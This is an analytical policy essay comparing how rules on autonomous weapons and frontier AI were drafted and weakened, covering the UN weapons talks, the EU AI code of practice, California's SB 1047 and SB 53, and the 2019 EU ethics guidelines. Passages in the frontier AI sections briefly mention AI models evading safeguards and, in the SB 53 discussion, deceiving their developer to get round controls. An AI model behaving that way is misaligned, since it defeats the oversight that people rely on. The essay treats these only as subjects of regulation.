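The requirements that opponents and defenders share mostly restate law that already applies to human soldiers. Each requirement specific to machines came from only one of the two camps. Combining their lists would therefore produce a noticeably fuller list than either camp's own, but keeping only the shared requirements would leave little that governments had not already accepted.

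### The 2019 roadmap

Arkin wrote the roadmap with six others, and the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published it in October 2019 as *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. Two of the six, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, had campaigned for a ban. A third, the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomy in weapons. The other three were the computer scientists Leslie Kaelbling, Dorsa Sadigh and Bart Selman.

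Arkin, Russell, Walsh and others proposed that states consider a five-year, renewable moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using lethal autonomous weapons that target people. It would not cover weapons aimed at vehicles or equipment, research into reducing harm to civilians, or weapons used within a limited time and area against a specific person whom a human has already chosen. One aim was to ensure that anti-personnel weapons could comply with the law at least as well as humans before anyone fielded them. The proposal thus combined Arkin's performance test with a prohibition that Russell and Walsh could support.

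The rest of the roadmap covers principles for human involvement, the risk of accidental escalation, the spread of weapons to criminals and terrorists, and research on reducing civilian harm. Under its more specific proposals, autonomous weapons should not start hostilities without explicit human authorisation, and armies should not jam the signals an opponent uses to recall its own weapons. The second proposal addresses the hazard of two armies' machines reacting to each other. Human Rights Watch's main arguments and Arkin's governor do not cover this hazard because both concern a single weapon and its target.

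The group left open what should happen when the moratorium ends. It named equal or better legal compliance as a condition for deployment and said others might apply, which leaves room for the dignity objection without accepting or rejecting it. The time limit made the compromise possible because it did not require Arkin to give up on the technology or the campaigners to approve it.

The agreement was also easier to reach than a treaty, because seven people signed as individuals and no army had to change its plans. The draft that governments were discussing by late 2025 did not include the moratorium. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that states had still not addressed weapons that target people.

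### A text with two tiers

Governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reported that the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the countries that opposed a ban in 2021. Two years later, the parties gave a group of government experts the more modest task of formulating "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025).

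The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has two tiers. The first prohibits outright the use of any lethal autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. The second tier regulates the rest. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should ensure the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement.

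The first tier adds little protection, because using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal. The second tier would add most of the new requirements, but it usually says "should". Some of the wording is also loose. A weapon should allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a self-destruct or similar mechanism, so a weapon that nobody can deactivate would still conform if it self-destructed after an hour.

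The draft includes versions of all three shared requirements in the table, except for an explicit duty to hold fire when in doubt. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a softer form of the critics' demand for meaningful control. But it contains neither the critics' ban on selecting people as targets nor the advocates' comparison with soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, asked for the ban again before the last session. The ICRC (2026) also wanted to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude a school that troops have occupied.

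Nobody seems to have pushed as hard for the advocates' performance test. Russia repeated the claim that these weapons could reduce harm, but used it to argue that no new restrictions were necessary. Arkin had argued that the benefit must be proved first, but Russia left out that requirement.

Critics had already noticed gaps in January 2026. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes a meeting for observers (campaigners, international organisations and states outside the convention). Some pointed out that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. Others objected that legal reviews, testing and training were only recommendations. Participants also disliked a provision that lets states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

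### What changed by September

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, 5 September. The dates probably differ because the chair suggested on Friday that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline.

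IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the last day. They removed requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack, along with a provision on ethical considerations. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

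A week later, delegates described the result at a preparatory meeting, which is automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria regretted that a few delegations had "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute. Panama said that ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control were missing, and France listed further omissions. The table compares these accounts with the December draft.

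| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Absent | Absent |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | Removed |
| Legal review of modified weapons | States should carry it out after significant changes | Absent |
| Systems that change their own mission parameters | States should prevent significant changes without a human | No agreed limit |
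| Legal review of new weapons | States should carry it out | "Must" in the text before delegates earlier that day |

The measured loss depends heavily on which earlier draft is compared with the final report, as the words "predictability" and "reliability" show. Both were missing from the December draft, so if diplomats struck them out in September, they must have returned in 2026. A comparison of only the December draft with the final report would show no loss, while one that started from the text on the morning of the last day would show that two important words had gone.

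The deletions on modified weapons matter because a software update can change how a weapon recognises targets. Without a duty to review updates, the original legal review may no longer describe the weapon accurately. The United States told the preparatory meeting that the group had run out of time on this subject and should return to it. That is possible, since both France and the United States wanted to discuss the gap further. But a lack of time does not explain the removal of wording on ethics that had been in the draft for at least nine months.

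The text also gained a definition that depends on what a system "is capable of", according to the chair's reading in a United Nations transcript from earlier on 4 September. Proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or main function had failed. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the definition by marketing an armed drone as a surveillance aircraft. However, the definition appears to leave out a system that attacks a specific group of targets chosen by a human. The text covers a weapon instructed to attack any tank it finds, but may not cover one sent against a particular column of tanks that a commander has picked out.

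Israel had pushed in this direction during the drafting. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that once personnel have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement. This argument holds for a column of tanks moving through the desert, but less well if the weapon takes an hour to arrive and the tanks have by then driven into a town.

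### "Must" in a text that binds nobody

A requirement can lose content or legal force. It loses content when negotiators delete or blur what somebody has to do, and it loses legal force when the duty stays but nobody is bound to fulfil it. The dilution score from the comparison of drafts captures loss of content better than loss of legal force, because a verb such as "must" has little force unless the document creates obligations.

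On the last day, Turkey's delegate listed several paragraphs that contained "must", a stronger verb than the one used in December, and said they reflected only obligations each state already had. The list included the paragraph on legal reviews. Turkey also said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still described the report as a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations. So the group accepted the loss of content, at least as a starting point, and concentrated on legal force. The dispute over legal force took place at the convention's Review Conference in November.

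Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference did not vote, because it works by consensus. The successive proposals below come from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome agrees with news reports.

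| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Original proposal | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument |

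Most of these steps allowed a result with less legal force. A "protocol" would have been a treaty, whereas an "instrument" can be a declaration. The last step also removed the guarantee that the result would prohibit or restrict anything. Løvold attributes that change to Russia, which reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide on its legal form afterwards. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, defended the mandate as a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling it a "glass half full or half empty". The deleted safeguards could return during those two years, but any state can block them again.

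### Can a weaker text restrain more?

Defenders of the consensus approach argue that a modest text accepted by the military powers may protect more people than a strict treaty they refuse. South Korea and Japan stressed to the preparatory meeting the importance of keeping the major states involved. The argument has some force, because a ban signed only by countries without such weapons directly prevents very little.

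Suppose, for illustration, that the states that would refuse a strict treaty own 80% of all autonomous weapons, and that each weapon causes the same number of unlawful deaths. If the treaty halved the deaths caused by signatories' weapons, it would prevent 10% of the total. A weak treaty that every state accepted would have to prevent more than 10% of the deaths to do better.

A text prevents deaths only if it makes somebody act differently. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no obligations. If a country already believes it does everything the text requires, signing changes nothing at first, and the weak text contributes close to nothing in the calculation.

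The effect could grow with time. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement and called both necessary for complying with the law. An officer or a court could cite that position to a later government. This might matter soon. Tan reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and that the directive contains provisions similar to some that diplomats struck from the UN text. As long as the directive stands, the deletions may make little difference to American practice, but if the revision drops those provisions too, the UN text will no longer offer a fallback.

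Weakening a text also doesn't guarantee that the major powers will accept it. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI signed its declaration of shared principles, and the United States and China were not among them, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that set up three days of talks, although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Negotiators may therefore give up safeguards and still not win the major powers' signatures.

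A strict treaty can also influence countries that don't join it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet open trade in these mines almost stopped. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Opponents of autonomous weapons can reasonably cite the ban's influence on some non-members over a quarter of a century, while defenders can reasonably cite the withdrawals.

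States can pursue both texts. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, or 65 states, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Some of them may have meant negotiations that include Russia and the United States, so the majority might not hold. If it did, a smaller group could write the ban on targeting people and the duty to review software updates into a binding protocol while the experts continue to work on a text for everyone.

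## Frontier AI: joint statements, codes and laws written across the divide

People who disagree about frontier AI have written rules together in several ways. Unlike the Geneva talks, most of these did not give every participant a veto. The table compares four cases: a joint statement by researchers with opposing forecasts, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, two California bills, and an earlier set of EU ethics guidelines. The code gained exceptions, but its terms also became much clearer. California's law lost most of the direct restrictions on developers. One prohibition that the guidelines left out later became binding law.

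| Text | Who took part | Who wrote it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement (2025) | Researchers from two opposing groups | One researcher drafted it and the others rewrote it | Every author |
| EU code of practice (2024–2025) | Hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups | Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs | The chairs, but each company could refuse to sign |
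| California's SB 1047 and SB 53 (2024–2025) | Legislators, companies, campaigners and an academic working group | State senator Scott Wiener and his colleagues | A majority of legislators, subject to the governor's veto |
| EU ethics guidelines (2018–2019) | 52 experts, half of them from industry | Members of the group | The group, some of whose members threatened to leave |

### What two opposing groups of forecasters agree on

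*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the same month, predicts changes as gradual as those that followed electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why a "middle ground" between the two is hard to find.

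In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a statement from his conversations with both groups, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk Magazine published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on 12 November 2025.

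Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) list eleven points. Five are forecasts or definitions, such as the forecast that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. These might justify monitoring, but they don't require a developer to do anything. The other six concern alignment and policy, and five of them convert fairly easily into requirements. The wording and figures below are illustrative, and none of the researchers has endorsed them.

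| Agreed point | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. | Before an operator gives a model a new tool, a test must show that the safeguards hold even if the model tries to get round them. |
| Current AI systems should not control critical systems autonomously. | A named person must approve every command that an AI system sends to a nuclear weapon. |
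| Independent auditors should evaluate models during training and at the end of it. | An independent auditor must test the model every two months during training and once more before release. |
| Governments should build up technical expertise. | The government must employ at least 50 people who can test frontier models. |
| Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. | A developer must tell the regulator within seven days if an internal model scores 20% higher than its best public model on agreed tests. |

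The sixth point is that AI's spread through the economy is generally good. This point is a reason to measure how much each safeguard burdens ordinary users, though it doesn't lead to a safeguard itself.

Some of these points go further than the code or the California law, neither of which, for example, requires independent audits throughout training. So a consensus rule doesn't always leave only weak requirements. It helped that no company had to commit to paying for the audits, and that both groups already wanted safeguards. Like the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, they differ mainly in their forecasts. Nobody involved represented the view that safety rules for AI would do more harm than good.

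The statement also leaves out some of the hardest questions. It names no test result that would oblige a developer to stop training or withhold a model. Its rule on critical systems covers only current AI, because *AI 2027* holds that it may make sense to hand over important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe. A requirement based on this rule would have to specify what evidence would lift the restriction, and the groups might well disagree about that.

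They already disagree about how long controls can work without alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other controls to help manage AI's effects, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. The statement records this dispute beside the agreed point, much like a common core with published dissents. It does not include Carlini's first draft, so outsiders cannot tell what the group dropped to reach agreement.

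### Four versions of a rule on outside testing

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice describes one way to fulfil them. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, chose the code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew another 354. Companies could also put their case to the chairs in separate workshops.

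Testing by outsiders before release was among the most disputed measures. Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of every model covered by the safety rules. The draft did not say how much testing was sufficient or who counted as an expert. It asked readers for suggestions on who could do the testing and when it would be appropriate.

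The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required a company to use outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests.

The chairs explained these changes in the draft. Companies had argued that there were few qualified assessors and that the rule could become a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted strict, mandatory testing. The chairs tried to satisfy both groups by specifying when outside testing was necessary and adding that a company could disagree with the assessors' recommendations. They also defined who qualified as an assessor and promised assessors enough access, time and information.

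Neither camp was satisfied with the third draft, published in March 2025. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposed that the code only encourage outside assessment, and only if the model posed additional risk, the company lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. In the second draft, either additional risk or a lack of expertise had been enough to trigger the duty. Requiring all three conditions would have made a large difference, because a big developer with its own experts might never meet them all.

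On the other side, the *Position Statement* (2025) from interface, a think tank, called stringent third-party assessments vital. In a joint letter published by the digital rights organisation CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that outsiders would assess only the risks that a company had itself identified. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

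The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, came out in July 2025. It requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model on the risk in question, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the company must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

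Whether the rule became weaker depends on which drafts one compares and which changes one counts. The first draft had no exceptions, but a company could have called almost any amount of testing "sufficient". The final text has two exceptions and much more detail. Under it, evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The exceptions would count as losses in a dilution score, and the added details would go in the separate record of stricter changes.

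Compared with the second draft, the final text removed one trigger for outside evaluation and tightened another. A company that lacks expertise no longer needs outside evaluators if its model is similar to a safe one, but it must now meet specific conditions to claim similarity. Its model must score no higher than the older, safe model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no materially different way to cause the harm. A model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, the kind that most needs outside testing, should therefore not qualify.

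Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what this means in practice. The final appendix on outside evaluation also omits the second draft's promise that assessors could report their results independently. Even so, the code is specific enough for outsiders to compare developers' practices against it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) does for eight developers in the United States and China.

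### Near misses and missing rights

A near miss is an event that almost becomes a serious incident, for example when an AI agent starts to shut down a power station and an operator notices just in time. The first draft of the code would have required companies to report near misses, but the second only encouraged it.

The chairs said the first draft was inconsistent because its main commitment on incidents did not mention near misses. When the third draft brought them back as an obligation, the industry submission argued for removing them again, partly because the AI Act doesn't mention them in this context. Under the final text, a company can include data on near misses in its report on a serious incident. This is less useful than separate reporting, since the point of studying near misses is to prevent serious incidents.

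The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped many of the code's performance indicators. Two of these, in the second draft, would have given outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of asking and let them publish their findings after giving 60 days' notice. A summary by the legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) describes the change as giving companies room in how they achieve the code's aims. The change also makes it harder for an inspector to say that a company has failed. Not every company wanted a less demanding text. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* complained that the third draft discouraged developers from sharing evaluations.

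Civil society groups objected most strongly to the list of risks. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, includes harm to fundamental rights. But CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the third draft left discrimination and privacy off the list of risks every company had to assess, and included them only in an appendix of risks for possible consideration. The CAIDP, a policy centre that took part in the working groups, said the draft was moving further from the spirit of the Act.

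The final text requires every company to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies had asked the chairs to remove manipulation, but it stayed. Risks to rights were not put back on the list, but they are one of five broad types of risk that a company must draw on when it looks for further risks, with discrimination and privacy among the examples. Critics therefore got a requirement that companies look for threats to rights, but a company can still conclude that its model poses none large enough to count.

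### How the EU applies the code in 2026

Companies may refuse to sign the code, but they must still comply with the Act. Meta refused in July 2025, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports Meta's complaint that the code goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Google and OpenAI agreed to sign. By 2026 most of the relevant companies had signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

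Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model taken off the market. It prefers to start with a technical discussion with the company, and it may use its formal powers if that is not enough. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

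Some safeguards that the chairs weakened or left vague have since appeared outside the code. The second draft had detailed indicators for protecting whistleblowers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third had cut these protections. When the chairs published the final text, they said existing law left gaps and recommended a dedicated reporting channel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced such a channel in August. It also lists threats to fundamental rights, alongside the code's four risks, among the things that providers of the most advanced models must address.

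Guidance can supply missing detail too. The code tells companies to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) added a detailed checklist for doing so. Issuing guidance is quicker than renegotiating the code, but critics and companies have less say in it than they had in the code's drafts.

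### California's narrower second law

SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of extinction from AI, co-sponsored the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In August, after criticism from Anthropic and others, legislators removed a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature passed the weaker bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

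Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and asked for rules better grounded in evidence.

Newsom turned to a group of academics and policy experts. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the EU code, was one of the lead writers. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report favoured public disclosure, third-party assessment,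 incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but endorsed no bill.

Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to reflect much of this advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | The developer must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. | The developer must publish its own safety framework and follow it. |
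| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully before training begins. | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No audit, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Cloud customers | Operators of large computing clusters must check who is buying enough capacity to train a covered model. | No such duty |
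| Models used only inside the company | No regular report on their risks | The developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that causes harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

The largest loss is the duty not to release a dangerous model. SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, so the protection depends on what the developer writes. The state can enforce a developer's promise to delay any model that helps novices build a biological weapon, but it has little to enforce if the developer promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The maximum penalty also fell. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first harmful violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing power.

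SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, whereas SB 1047 would have counted any such theft that increased the risk of critical harm. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also explicitly covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Members of the public can report incidents too, and the state must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

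SB 53 does not resolve the main objection in the veto message, since it too leaves out small, specialised models. This suggests that Newsom cared at least as much about what the law required as about which models it covered. A more generous reading is that an imperfect threshold does less damage in a disclosure rule, because disclosure interferes less with developers than a ban on release.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The final version only requires developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. By contrast, companies that sign the EU code must have outside evaluators test their models unless one of the code's two exceptions applies.

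### Red lines in the EU guidelines of 2019

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 23 members from companies, or 26 including industry associations. The group also included four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

The group asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines. They held workshops and listed several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger says that industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC attributes the deletion mainly to Cecilia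 Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

In *AI at the service of society*, slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) complained that "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." The published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* do state that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", but they discuss all four subjects from the list as concerns rather than red lines. For example, they allow citizen scoring if there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair, which replaces a prohibition with conditions that somebody has to interpret.

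Industry was not responsible for every deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of humans. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. The final text mentions them only in a footnote, according to which some members take such risks seriously and many others consider them unrealistic. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not adopt, expressed his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019).

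In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

The group's next task was to advise the Commission on policy. Pachl, a consumer advocate, and Bonefeld-Dahl, an industry lobbyist, were jointly responsible for drafting the proposals. The recommendations, published in June 2019, called for a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals with AI, one of the prohibitions the group had refused to label a "red line" in April. The AI Act later prohibited social scoring, as *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes.

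### Lobbying, evidence, legal limits or tactics

Lobbying probably explains some of these changes. Half of the expert group came from industry, and the chairs of the EU code openly linked some exceptions to companies' concerns. But companies also wanted the code to make outside testing voluntary and to remove manipulation from the list of risks, and they got neither. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage thought that feedback was correcting both overreach and underreach, but that was before the third draft, which drew the sharpest complaints about dilution.

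People drafting a code also have less freedom than legislators, because a code that explains how to comply with a law cannot easily add duties to it. The industry submission cites a passage in the AI Act's preamble that lets companies choose internal or external testing as appropriate, and the chairs mention "challenging legal constraints". These constraints plausibly explain the exceptions to outside testing and the treatment of near misses. They do not explain why the third draft made it optional to consider risks to fundamental rights, and here the critics have the stronger legal argument because the Act names those risks.

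Better evidence can also justify a weaker requirement. If few people are qualified to test a frontier model, a strict rule could delay releases without making anyone safer. That shortage was a reasonable argument for an exception in 2024, but more for a temporary exception than a permanent one. The chairs recommended reviewing the code about every two years, and a review could remove the exception once there are enough evaluators.

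In California, the evidence supported stricter rules. The working group's final report found that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown even since its March 2025 draft. Legislators later removed the audits from SB 53 anyway. Cost, opposition from companies or fear of another veto, rather than new evidence of lower risk, could explain that decision.

Deliberate narrowing fits the California case best. Wiener wrote both bills, and after the first failed he dropped the provisions that had attracted the most opposition. Anthropic, which had given the final SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53. If the realistic alternative was another veto, SB 53 was a gain, because an enforceable duty to report incidents protects people more than a stricter bill that never takes effect. But Newsom never had to decide on the version of SB 53 with audits, so nobody knows whether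 he would have signed it. Concessions had not prevented his veto of SB 1047 in 2024.

The quality of the record affects how well outsiders can judge these explanations. The second draft of the EU code includes reasons for changes to individual measures, so readers can compare them with what companies and campaigners had asked for. California publishes every version of a bill but gives no reasons for the amendments. Much of the account of the expert group comes from members unhappy with the result, and the lobbyist they blame did not give her side.
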